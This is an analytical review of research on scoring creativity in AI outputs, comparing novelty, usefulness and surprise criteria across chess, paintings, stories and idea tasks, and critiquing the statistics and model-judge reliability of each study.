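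A joke illustrates the eighth postulate. "To be frank, I'd have to change my personality" is an ordinary remark, but replacing the last word with "name" makes it a pun. Conversely, *The Magnificent Seven* looks very different from *Seven Samurai* because it moves the story from feudal Japan to the American West, but someone who has seen one film won't find the plot of the other very surprising.

The formula is

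creativity = newness^α × value^β × surprise^γ

The exponents set the importance of each criterion in a particular field. If α is 2, halving newness cuts the score to a quarter. Unlike Kim and Runco's exponents, these don't have to sum to 1.

The postulates rule out sums, but Yang and Tuzhilin acknowledge that their formula is one of several possibilities. Taking the lowest of the three scores also satisfies all eight postulates, though it fails a separate requirement that the formula be differentiable (free of sharp corners). None of the postulates requires creativity to increase when an object becomes more valuable.

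### Chess moves and paintings

Yang and Tuzhilin tested the formula on a database of 94,565 chess games. A move's newness is 1 if nobody had played it in an earlier game and 0 otherwise. Its value comes from Stockfish, a chess program that estimates which side is winning. Its surprise is the distance between the move's embedding and the average embedding of the moves that earlier players made in the same position, with common moves counting for more.

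To find out which moves people considered creative, the researchers collected about 17,000 expert comments that used "creative" or a similar word. They then used three language models to check whether each comment was about creativity, and kept only the cases where the models' answers matched. This left 639 moves, 78% of them labeled creative. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate the exponents from these labels.

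The main result is an AUC of 0.636, which means that a randomly chosen creative move scores higher than a randomly chosen uncreative one about 64% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Yang and Tuzhilin call the result satisfactory for such a difficult task and compare it with an AUC of 0.60 in a medical study, but the tasks are unrelated, so the comparison is of little use.

The 0.636 also comes from a more flexible version of the model, which replaces the powers in the formula with curves fitted to the data. The formula itself reached 0.618, with a standard deviation of 0.08 across five rounds of testing, so in some rounds it may have done little better than guessing. The study did not compare either version with a sum of the same three scores or with surprise alone, so it provides no evidence that multiplying works better than adding.

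The measures have problems too. Stockfish's estimate is positive when White is ahead and negative when Black is. Yang and Tuzhilin write that they used it directly, so a winning move by Black would have a negative value. To estimate the exponents, they take the logarithm of each score, but zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, and they describe no adjustment for this. Many positions after the opening have also never occurred before, so there are no earlier moves from which to calculate surprise.

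The labels are somewhat biased toward the formula. One question the language models answered was whether a comment mentioned or implied creativity, defined in brackets as novelty plus value plus surprise. A comment praising a move as creative in some other sense was therefore less likely to pass the check.

For paintings, Yang and Tuzhilin used 355,551 auction records. They measured newness as a painting's distance from the most similar earlier painting, surprise as its improbability under a statistical model of earlier paintings, and value as its highest auction price, adjusted for inflation. They argue that serious collectors can judge what a painting is worth, and that the highest price over time reflects its lasting value, as with van Gogh. But price also depends on the artist's fame and the painting's size and condition, and collectors may pay more for a painting because critics already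 call it creative.

Three language models searched the web and wrote comments on works by Pablo Picasso, Pierre-Auguste Renoir and Käthe Kollwitz. Another program turned each comment into a probability that it was positive about the work's creativity. This gave 1,862 labeled paintings without any person rating them for creativity. The language models described most of the paintings as creative.

The formula predicted these labels with an average error of 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1, but almost any prediction would have a small error if nearly all the labels were similar. The error was also the same to four decimal places, 0.0287, with three different image embeddings. Newness and surprise depend on the embedding, while price doesn't, so changing the embedding should have changed the error if newness and surprise had contributed much to the predictions.

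### Using the scores to train a model

A combined score can also serve as a training signal. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, adapt a common training method that uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. People have preferred one answer in each pair, and training makes the model more likely to produce that answer and less likely to produce the other. Normally every pair counts equally. In the new method, a pair counts for more if the preferred answer scores well on four measures:

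weight of a pair = a × diversity + b × novelty + c × surprise + d × quality

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers mostly set a, b, c and d to 1 or 0. With all four set to 1, a preferred answer that scores 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6 has a weight of 3.0. One that scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.8 has a weight of 1.4, so it counts less than half as much in training. Adding the scores is less risky here than in an evaluation, because people have already chosen the better answer in each pair.

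Diversity is an answer's average distance from the other preferred answers to the prompt. Surprise is its perplexity under another language model, and quality is a score from a model trained to predict human preferences. Novelty is the difference between the average distance between words in an answer and the same average for the other answers. A difference in either direction counts, so an answer whose words are unusually alike is also novel.

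The training data came from psychologists' creativity tests, with tasks such as finding new uses for objects, inventing metaphors and proposing hypotheses. The researchers formed 42,058 pairs from answers that people had rated. They trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared them with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The larger models scored high on quality but low on novelty, diversity and surprise, while the newly trained ones did well on all four. Training with one signal alone produced the best score on that measure. Adding the quality signal raised quality but lowered the score on the measure it was paired with. These results show that the training worked as intended, but they are weak evidence that the answers were more creative, because novelty, diversity and surprise were used both to train the models and to test them.

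The human evaluation is more independent. Fifteen people made 320 comparisons between endings to unfinished sentences. The model trained on novelty, diversity and surprise beat every model it was compared with, including GPT-4o, and the one also trained on quality did slightly worse. However, the instructions were to focus on how "original, unique, and innovative" an idea felt and didn't mention usefulness, which gave an advantage to a model trained without the quality signal.

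The model trained on surprise alone completed a sentence beginning "At a sleepover we" with "Operate on each other to implant a permanent adrenaline gland." Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that their models were more likely to give unsafe or toxic answers, even to harmless prompts. Some of the training data came from tests of malevolent creativity, which ask people for ways to take revenge or sabotage someone, so the new signals may not be the only cause.

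## Whether the three criteria measure different things

If the surprise score always rises and falls with the originality score, it adds no information, and including both in an average can count one quality twice. Researchers usually check for this by calculating the correlation between scores. A correlation near 1 suggests that two scores measure the same thing, and one near 0 suggests that they are unrelated. A negative correlation means that outputs that score high on one criterion tend to score low on the other.

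### Originality and usefulness

*Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test* (Stevenson, Smal and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of a language model on all three criteria. In an earlier study, 42 students at the University of Amsterdam had listed creative uses for a book, a fork and a tin can, with two minutes for each object. The researchers gave the same objects to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 144 runs. After they removed invalid answers, 774 human answers and 781 from GPT-3 remained.

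The researchers translated the students' Dutch answers into English and deleted numbering and stock phrases that could have revealed the source. Two trained judges, who didn't know which answers came from GPT-3, rated originality, usefulness and surprise from 1 to 5. The researchers checked the judges' agreement on about a tenth of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.57 for originality, 0.68 for usefulness and 0.67 for surprise. Excluding invalid answers raised these scores to 0.78, 0.70 and 0.79. The invalid answers hardly affected agreement on usefulness, perhaps because judges can easily agree that nonsense is useless but not on whether it is original.

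The students scored an estimated 0.17 higher than GPT-3 on originality and 0.14 higher on surprise. The difference in surprise was borderline, since chance alone would produce one that large about one time in 20. GPT-3 scored 0.55 higher on usefulness. One printed list of human answers includes using tin cans as a knife, wallpaper and a reminder of Andy Warhol. GPT-3's list includes a herb garden, a wind chime and candle holders.

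Originality and usefulness had a correlation of −0.56 in the students' answers and −0.61 in GPT-3's. They are clearly not the same thing, and the conflict between them may be stronger than these figures suggest, because random errors in ratings weaken correlations. A standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

Correcting the students' correlation for measurement error, with the agreement figures as reliabilities, changes it from −0.56 to −0.56 ÷ √(0.78 × 0.70), or −0.76. This correction assumes that errors on the two criteria are independent, which may not be true when the same judge rates both.

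The comparison between people and GPT-3 is now mainly of historical interest. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) lists later comparisons on divergent tasks, in which people did better in some and models in others. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity in Humans* (2026) used a different task. When ideas had to start from a user's needs, raters found every model's ideas more original than people's. When ideas had to draw on another domain, OpenAI's o3 averaged 3.83 for originality, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.76 and people averaged 2.93.

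*CreativityNeuro* (2026) repeats the alternative uses test with six newer models and has people rate originality, surprise and usefulness. It compares each model with an adjusted version of itself rather than with people. Ten people rate each answer, and the analysis measures each rating against that rater's own average. Other studies of the criteria could do the same, because a rater who gives high marks for everything makes the three criteria look more alike than they are.

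### Originality and surprise

It is less clear whether surprise differs from originality. *An Investigation on Factors Triggering Surprise* (Becattini, Borgianni and colleagues, 2015) finds three views among design researchers. Some treat surprise as a form of novelty, some as a separate dimension, and some as an emotional reaction to a new product.

Salamanca, Gómez-Marín and Jordà studied this with music in *The Dynamic Creativity of Proto-artifacts in Generative Computational Co-creation*. A program generated 18 pieces of ambient music, and 43 listeners heard a minute of each. The listeners, who didn't know that a machine had composed the pieces, acted as producers choosing material for an album and rated each piece from 1 to 6 for surprise, value and novelty. The researchers repeated two pieces to check consistency and discarded the answers of three listeners whose ratings of the same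 piece differed by more than three points.

The average ratings were 4.12 for value, 3.86 for surprise and 3.72 for novelty. Value was rated significantly higher than the other two, but surprise and novelty did not differ significantly. Salamanca and colleagues conclude that listeners can't tell novelty and surprise apart, and that value and originality are enough for judging unfinished work.

The averages don't show whether novelty and surprise measure different things. Suppose a listener gives four pieces 1, 2, 5 and 6 for novelty, and 6, 5, 2 and 1 for surprise. Both averages are 3.5, although the most novel piece is the least surprising. Averages can also differ when two scales measure the same thing, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Salamanca and colleagues needed to check whether the same pieces scored high on both criteria, but they don't report any correlations.

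Their method would also merge value and surprise, which they want to keep apart, because the two did not differ significantly among listeners with little musical training either.

Rossignol and colleagues, who defend three criteria for music, describe the study as showing that value and novelty are enough to predict creative merit. But the listeners never rated creative merit as a whole, so the study could not show this. Rossignol and colleagues argue that people struggle to separate novelty from surprise by introspection, but that a computer can separate them in a finished piece. A piece that repeats one strange chord for three minutes may be unlike anything in a music library, yet a listener can predict the rest of it after ten seconds. An ordinary waltz that stops in the middle of a bar is surprising, even though it resembles many other pieces.

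These examples show that the concepts differ. Rossignol and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the measurements differ in practice. Their argument also has a drawback, because if people can't report surprise separately from novelty, their ratings can't confirm that a formula for surprise is right.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) provides better evidence about people's ratings. Evaluators rated metaphors from 0 to 100 on novelty, surprise, appropriateness and the quality of an accompanying explanation. The researchers averaged novelty and surprise into one score and report a reliability of 0.86 for it. For a score made of two ratings, the usual formula is

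reliability = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

where r is the correlation between the ratings. A reliability of 0.86 therefore implies a correlation of about 0.75. Novelty and surprise overlapped heavily, but about as much as appropriateness and the quality of the explanation did, and few people would call those the same thing.

### When a formula does the scoring

In Yang and Tuzhilin's study of chess moves and paintings, computed scores overlap less than ratings do. *Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* reports these correlations:

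| Pair | Chess moves | Paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Newness and surprise | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Surprise and value | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Newness and value | −0.15 | 0.04 |

Yang and Tuzhilin conclude that newness and surprise are related but distinct. The chess correlation probably understates how closely they are related, because a move's newness can only be 0 or 1, while its surprise can take any value. If surprise followed a bell curve and a move counted as new exactly when its surprise was above average, the correlation would still be only about 0.8. If only the most surprising tenth of moves counted as new, it would be below 0.6.

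The chess correlations with value mean very little, because a winning move by Black has a negative value. If surprising moves were good for whichever side played them, White's moves would raise the correlation and Black's would lower it, leaving it close to zero.

Among the paintings, a near copy of a very odd earlier work scores low on newness, because it resembles that work, and high on surprise, because it resembles little else. This is hardly the difference the theory intends, since the copy won't surprise anyone who knows the original.

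C²-Eval uses both formulas and a model judge, so it allows a direct comparison. Across the 13 text models, the scores that He and colleagues published give these correlations:

| Task | Scored by | Usefulness and originality | Originality and surprise | Usefulness and surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | formulas | −0.28 | 0.35 | −0.50 |
| Programming | formulas | 0.86 | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| Stories | model judge | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
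| Practical ideas | model judge | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

For practical ideas, the originality and surprise scores rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.997 before rounding. A model's surprise score can be predicted from its originality score to within about two points, so it adds almost nothing to a comparison of these models. For stories, surprise correlates even more strongly with usefulness than with originality, which no theory of creativity predicts.

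The formulas separate surprise from the other two criteria, but that doesn't show that they measure it correctly. C²-Eval's surprise score partly reflects how each model uses the confidence scale, and a score that mostly reflected that use would also have a low correlation with originality. A low correlation is therefore evidence for a separate criterion only if other evidence shows that each score measures what it is supposed to.

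The table also shows usefulness and originality rising together on three of the four tasks, while Stevenson and colleagues found them in conflict. The results are compatible because the table compares models and the study compares answers. A strong model can beat a weak one on both criteria even if its most original answers are its least useful. Showing whether two criteria differ for individual outputs therefore requires scores for each output rather than averages for whole models.

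### Overlap in the scoring guides

Some of the correlation between criteria comes from the instructions to the judges. In C²-Eval's guide for stories, "unexpected ideas" count toward both originality and surprise. The surprise scale gives 3 to 4 points for surprises that improve the story's "interest and originality", so a judge has to consider originality to score surprise.

Usefulness also overlaps with the other two criteria. To score above 4 for usefulness, a story must be "creatively expanding upon the prompt", and to score above 4 for surprise, its developments must be "highly surprising yet fitting". So a judge who follows the guide can't give top marks for surprise to a twist that makes no sense. This is consistent with Bruner's idea of effective surprise, but it helps explain why scores for usefulness and surprise have a correlation of 0.99 on stories.

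The protocol that Stevenson and colleagues used has a similar condition. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) reprints the protocol's surprise scale, on which a use gets 5 points if it violates expectations and is not "pointless or impossible". A surprising but pointless use gets 3. Judges should therefore give different surprise scores to two equally unexpected answers if only one would work, even though the answers differ in usefulness.

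One of the protocol's examples of a very surprising use is tin can wallpaper, which is also in the printed list of human answers. The examples may have slightly favored the students if they came from earlier human answers.

In the metaphor study, the novelty question describes a novel metaphor as one that "is unexpected", and the surprise question is whether the metaphor catches the reader off guard. Evaluators who read both questions carefully would give similar answers, so some of the 0.75 correlation probably comes from the wording.

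*Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on marketing ideas, gives its model judges an instruction called the Surprise prompt, but describes it as rewarding "originality above all". Judges given this prompt rank the models in broadly the same order as judges told to act as a creative strategist. A researcher who used scores from the Surprise prompt to measure surprise, alongside usefulness and originality, would be measuring originality twice.

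Rewriting the guides would remove some of the overlap. Originality could depend only on whether similar outputs already exist, and surprise only on what the judge expected before seeing the output. Different people could also rate each criterion, so that a judge's opinion of one doesn't affect their score for another. Some correlation would remain because rare outputs are often unexpected, but it would no longer come from the instructions.

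### What people mean by "creative"

Another test of a criterion is whether it helps predict people's overall judgments of creativity. *Are Creative Ideas Novel and Useful?* (Diedrich, Benedek and colleagues, 2015) applied this test to the two-criterion definition. In the study, 1,500 people gave verbal and drawn responses to creativity tests, and 18 judges rated the ideas for novelty, usefulness or creativity.

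Diedrich and colleagues found that novelty predicted creativity ratings better than usefulness did, and that usefulness made little difference unless an idea was highly novel. They therefore call novelty a first-order criterion and usefulness a second-order one.

This fits multiplying the scores better than averaging them, because a gain in usefulness raises a product more when novelty is high but raises an average by the same amount whatever the novelty.

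Berni, Borgianni and Basso found something similar when more than 70 people judged eight products. Novelty was the main predictor of perceived creativity, and usefulness had a minor effect. The participants were ordinary people, and the researchers note that the definition of creativity as novelty plus usefulness applies mainly to engineering and to experts.

Whether the students or GPT-3 were more creative in the 2022 comparison depends on how the criteria are weighted. Stevenson and colleagues conclude that the students were, citing Diedrich and colleagues for the view that originality matters more. Averaging the three criteria equally, as C²-Eval does, would have put GPT-3 ahead by about 0.08 points, and averaging only originality and usefulness would have put it ahead by about 0.19. The lead is smaller with surprise included because the students scored higher on surprise, as they did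 on originality.

A duplicate criterion can even cancel out another one. Suppose originality and usefulness have a correlation of −0.56, as they did for the students, and surprise nearly duplicates originality, with a correlation of 0.9 with originality and −0.56 with usefulness. Suppose also that all three scores vary by the same amount. The average of originality and usefulness then has a correlation of 0.47 with usefulness, so more useful answers tend to score higher. Adding surprise to the average lowers that correlation to slightly below zero, so more useful answers no longer tend to score higher.

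Some evidence suggests that surprise affects creativity ratings independently of the idea itself. *Subjective semantic surprise resulting from divided attention biases evaluations* reports that dividing raters' attention can change how surprising they find an idea, which changes how creative they think it is. The idea's usefulness and rarity stay the same, so neither can explain the change. This supports Simonton's view that surprise makes a separate contribution. But the paper calls the effect a bias, and evaluators are unlikely to want a model's score to depend on how distracted the judges were.

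### What would justify a third score

A method that is sure to work can produce an original and useful result without surprising anyone, so surprise could matter as a third criterion. To justify scoring surprise separately in an evaluation, researchers also need to show that the score improves predictions of creativity when originality and usefulness are already known.

The benefit of adding surprise to a prediction of overall creativity ratings depends on how much it overlaps with originality. If originality has a correlation of 0.70 with the ratings and surprise has a correlation of 0.65, originality alone explains 49% of the variation in the ratings. The table shows how adding surprise changes this percentage, leaving usefulness aside.

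| Correlation between originality and surprise | Variation explained by both | Gain from surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48, as in chess | 62% | 13 points |
| 0.75, as for metaphors | 53% | 4 points |
| 0.95 | 49% | almost none |

Surprise can still be useful at a correlation of 0.75, but it adds so little that a study would need many ratings to detect the gain reliably. The overall ratings should also come from people who don't score the separate criteria and whose instructions don't define creativity as the sum of the three, because that definition would require them to count surprise.

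In *Evaluating Poetry*, Chaudhuri, Pickering and Bhattacharya (2024) came close to testing whether the criteria measure different things. They had 96 people rate 25 poems for surprise, originality, usefulness and overall creativity, among other qualities, and modeled which ratings predicted creativity. But the same people gave all the ratings, so a reader who loved a poem may have rated it higher on everything. Yang and Tuzhilin report results only for their formula with all three criteria. They could have run a similar test on their 639 labeled chess moves by removing surprise from the formula and comparing the predictions.

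An experiment could also change surprise while keeping originality fixed. One group of judges would read a story as usual, and another would first read a one-sentence summary of the twist. The summary doesn't change how many similar stories exist, so it should lower the surprise ratings but not the originality ratings. If both fell by the same amount, the judges would not be distinguishing the two criteria. If only surprise fell, the judges could tell them apart, and the researchers could check the overall creativity ratings. If those fell too, that would be good evidence for scoring surprise separately. If they stayed the same, surprise would be a separate reaction but not part of what the judges mean by creativity.

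## Whether human raters, model judges and automatic scores agree

To check an automatic score, researchers have people rate the same outputs and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. A program can't agree perfectly with every rater, because raters disagree with each other. If two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.5, a program that reaches 0.5 with each of them is doing about as well as another person would.

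### A test on short stories

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) ran this check on all three criteria in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. They took 100 human stories from WritingPrompts, a collection C²-Eval also uses, and had five models each write 20 stories from other prompts in it. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3.

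People and a model judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, including the triplet, novelty, value, elaboration (richness of detail) and overall creativity. Neither the people nor the model were told who had written each story. The 115 human raters, who ranged from professors to people outside universities, gave 441 sets of ratings, an average of 2.2 per story. Tutone and colleagues don't report how well the human raters agreed with each other, so we can't tell whether the model agreed with people as closely as people agreed among themselves.

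| Criterion | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |

The differences in people's ratings are small enough to be due to chance. The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all three criteria. It gave every AI story 5 for originality and 5 for overall creativity, so it could not have ranked the five models.

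Tutone and colleagues call Llama's preference for the AI stories a self-preference, but Llama wrote none of them, so it is at most a preference for AI writing in general. People's average ratings were also higher for the AI stories on ten of the 11 dimensions, although the difference was clear only for elaboration and authenticity. Llama's ratings therefore mostly exaggerated a difference that was also present in people's ratings. The exception was surprise, on which people rated the human stories slightly higher.

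On the human stories alone, the judge's surprise scores had almost no relation to people's. Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of two sets of scores, was 0.01 for surprise, 0.23 for overall creativity and highest for elaboration, at 0.31. This measure tends to give lower numbers than an ordinary correlation. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, 0.23 would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.35.

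The judge's usefulness scores mean little. Tutone and colleagues defined usefulness as how well a story answers its prompt, but they gave the judge only the definition and the story, so it had to guess the prompt. Its scores for the AI stories vary so widely that almost every story must have received either 1 or 5.

Translation may also have affected the human ratings. About 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and the website offered every story in English and Italian. Many raters probably read the human stories in Gemini 3 Pro's Italian translation, which could have made them seem more like the AI stories.

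### The automatic measures

Tutone and colleagues also calculated seven automatic scores. One was perplexity, and another was the Creativity Index, which is based on searching the web for a text's phrases. Of the other five, one measured the variety of words, one measured how much the meaning varied from sentence to sentence, and three measured the repetition of grammatical patterns.

None of the automatic scores came close to replacing a human rater. The Creativity Index correlated at 0.07 with people's creativity ratings and at most 0.11 with their ratings on any other dimension. With 200 stories, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.1. Perplexity had a weak negative correlation with ratings on nearly every dimension, reaching −0.23 for effectiveness, so people slightly preferred more predictable text. The strongest positive correlation was 0.29, between repetitive grammar and elaboration.

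Disagreement among the raters lowers all these figures, but correcting for it would probably still leave them low. Even if any two raters' scores correlated at only 0.3, the correction would raise the Creativity Index's figure from 0.07 to just 0.10.

The researchers also compared the judge's ratings with perplexity calculated from the same Llama model. The stories that were hardest for Llama to predict tended to get lower scores for originality and novelty, and slightly lower ones for surprise. Using Llama to measure surprise would therefore give conflicting results, depending on whether an evaluator used its probabilities or its ratings.

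### What people and the judge count as creative

People's ratings of overall creativity correlated with all ten other dimensions, most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The model judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with elaboration and were unrelated to surprise or usefulness. Tutone and colleagues conclude that the model's scores measure something different from what people mean by creativity, and that they depend on surface features such as the amount of detail.

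This may be true, but the two sets of correlations come from different procedures. Each person rated a story on all 11 dimensions together, so a reader who enjoyed it could have marked it up on everything. The judge scored each dimension in a separate conversation, because its scores had been too similar in early trials when it gave them all at once. The human procedure therefore makes the dimensions look more closely related than the judge's does. The judge also gave 5 for creativity to every AI story and most human ones, so its correlations depend on the few human stories it marked down.

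The study has other limits, most of which Tutone and colleagues acknowledge. It used one judge, an open model from 2024 that they chose partly because it needs little computing power. It covered only short stories, which five models wrote at their default settings. The results are good evidence against using this judge for stories, but weak evidence about newer judges.

### Two comparisons from 2025

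In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues tested whether four measures could separate creative from uncreative work. They used 150 film plots written by humans and 150 by AI, 573 unconventional solutions to household problems and their conventional counterparts, and 513 accepted and 513 rejected research papers with similar scores for soundness and presentation. To check the labels, they showed annotators 30 pairs from each set, and the annotators picked the item labelled more creative 73% of the time.

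Perplexity barely differed between creative and uncreative items in any of the three fields. Grammatical patterns worked only for film plots: 97% of the AI plots contained at least one common pattern, compared with 77% of the human ones. The best model judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did somewhat better:

| Field | Creative items | Uncreative items |
|---|---|---|
| Film plots | 2.69 | 2.02 |
| Household solutions | 3.02 | 2.60 |
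| Research papers | 2.84 | 2.85 |

Lu, Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the judge as close to guessing on film plots, with an accuracy of 51%. That figure depends on a strict rule that counted a plot as creative only if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three of the 300 plots passed, all written by humans. If the scores in the table follow bell curves, a random human plot would outscore a random AI plot about 76% of the time, which is close to the annotators' 73%. The judge could therefore compare plots reasonably well, although it scored almost all of them too low to pass. The same calculation gives 62% for household solutions and 50% for research papers.

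A stronger objection to the model judge is that its verdicts are unstable. When the researchers asked whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional", about 20% of the verdicts contradicted the earlier ones. When they ran the same evaluation three times, the results were consistent only 40% of the time. On research papers, the highest correlation between any model's scores and the reviewers' was 0.23.

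Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, got much better results with engineering problems. Students had proposed solutions to problems such as traffic congestion, and at least three trained engineers had rated each solution for originality. The researchers then asked 72 other people with science or engineering degrees, and two small models, to rate some of the same solutions. About half of the people first saw three rated examples, and the models rated solutions both with and without the examples.

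| Raters | Correlation without examples | Correlation with examples |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini | 0.60 and 0.67 | 0.74 and 0.76 |

The correlations are with the engineers' combined score. Both models predicted it better than the 72 people did.

The models were less good at telling the parts of originality apart. The people and the models also rated how uncommon each solution was, how clever it was and how far it was from everyday ideas. The correlations among people's ratings ranged from 0.45 to 0.67. The models' were higher, and with examples some reached 0.99. The examples made the models' originality scores more accurate, but their other scores then added almost no information. Distance from everyday ideas is similar to surprise, since its rating guide gave higher scores to "non-obvious solutions", so a single judge that scores originality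 and surprise in the same response may also fail to separate them.

### Bias toward AI writing

Of the two studies of stories and plots, one found that Llama favored AI stories over amateur ones from the internet, and the other found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet favored the plots of real films over AI-written ones. A judge's preference can therefore depend on how good the human writing is, and a study that compares AI text with only one kind of human text can't separate the judge's bias from a difference in quality.

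An experiment by Laurito and colleagues controls for this better because its five models chose between a human and an AI description of the same product, research paper or film. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the results to see whether each model favored its own writing beyond this general preference for AI text. The estimated difference was 1.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 3.4 points or more. Using a judge from a different company than the model under test may therefore do little to remove the bias toward AI text. The models in the experiment are now old, though, and they were choosing products rather than rating creativity.

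In half of the runs for which the researchers had recorded the order of the texts, that order also decided at least 40% of the choices. An evaluator who asks a judge to compare two stories should ask twice, with the order reversed the second time.

Labels saying who wrote a text can reverse which version judges prefer. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, had 556 people and 13 models compare passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4. Both groups favored text labeled as human-written, the models more strongly. In a larger test with 14 models, the bias toward the human label was 25.8 percentage points, whichever model had written the text. Tests should therefore hide the source from model judges as well as from people.

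### Which people to agree with

Human ratings also vary with who is rating. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers who had graduate training in creative writing with 516 other college-educated readers. When AI models were prompted with instructions and examples to imitate authors, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the others more often preferred the AI's. Agreement on writing quality was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08, little better than chance, among the others.

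A judge can't agree with both ordinary readers and experts when their preferences differ. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes such a split across earlier studies, in which ordinary readers often preferred AI texts and experts consistently preferred human ones. Tutone and colleagues mixed the two kinds of reader, which may partly explain why people's average scores for human and AI stories were so close.

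*CreativityPrism* keeps only the tasks on which human raters reach an agreement of at least 0.4, and then checks the model judge. This makes the judge's results easier to interpret, but it leaves out the tasks on which creativity is most a matter of taste.

### What can be scored automatically today

The evidence differs a lot by task. The table gives a rough verdict for each criterion.

| Task | Usefulness | Originality | Surprise |
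|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Yes, with good tests | Probably | Unchecked |
| Uses for objects | Roughly | Almost as well as a person | Clearly worse than a person |
| Research and design ideas | Uncertain | Fairly well | Unchecked |
| Stories | Uncertain | Partly | No |
| Images | Yes, for fit to the prompt | Fairly well | Poorly |

The most direct comparison of the three criteria is in *Breaking Homogeneity*. It uses Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, to rescore 139 of the uses for a book, a fork and a tin can that Stevenson and colleagues had collected, and compares its ratings with those of the two original human raters. These are the rank correlations:

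| Criterion | Model and first rater | Model and second rater | The two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Usefulness | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Surprise | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

The model's scores match people's about equally well on all three criteria, but people agree with each other much more on surprise than on originality. The model is therefore nearly as good as a second person for rating originality but much worse for rating surprise. Perhaps the two raters had similar expectations about forks and tin cans, and the model's scores reflected different ones.

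#### Usefulness

Tests can score a program's usefulness without a judge, though faulty tests and unwanted code can cause problems. For images, *ImagenWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 between a model's and people's ratings of how well an image fits its prompt, about as high as the agreement between people. The model's ratings didn't penalize visual defects such as unreadable text enough, so they are less reliable when usefulness includes image quality.

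Open-ended text is harder to judge. *Breaking Homogeneity* also tested its judge on 750 answers to general requests, each with about 25 human ratings for overall quality. The judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.16 with the average human ratings and were 0.69 points too high on average. Most of the answers were fairly good, which makes them hard to rank, but this doesn't fully explain the low correlation, because two halves of the human group had a correlation of 0.62 with each other on the same answers.

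Long, multi-step tasks are difficult for judges too. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) cites an agreement of 0.49 between people and a model on uses for objects, higher than the 0.39 between people. On a multi-step creative problem-solving test, it cites an agreement of only 0.31 between people and a model.

#### Originality

Stronger model judges agree more closely with experts on research ideas. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas on six dimensions without knowing which system had produced them. GPT-6 Astra's average correlation with the experts was 0.59, while the smaller Qwen3.8-27B's was 0.43. The experts' correlation with each other was 0.57. These averages cover more than originality, and both the experts and the models agreed least on soundness, which is closer to usefulness. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) tested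 originality separately. When GPT-5.1 chose the more original of two research proposals, it matched human annotators about 72% of the time. With only about 60 comparisons, the true figure could be roughly 60% to 83%.

The results for code are promising but limited. *CreativeBench* reports a rank correlation of 0.78 between its automatic creativity ranking and the judgments of three experts, all master's students in computer science. Its score multiplies novelty by correctness, so part of the agreement may come from correctness. *RPG* (2025), which tests systems that write whole software projects, reports a correlation of 0.96 between people's novelty scores and those of OpenAI's o3-mini. The comparison involved only two systems, and people rated one more than twice as novel as the other, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

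Counting new phrases is a poor way to find original writing in stories. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in human and AI fiction. An expression counted as creative if it was novel, made sense on its own and fitted its context. About 91% of the expressions in the quarter with the newest phrasing were not judged creative, partly because the writers marked only 7% of all expressions as novel. Counting new phrases also misses creative expressions with very common phrasing, such as "Even when you're here, you're not here", which one writer judged creative in its context. In a separate set of texts, a model judge's novelty ratings matched expert preferences better than the phrase count did.

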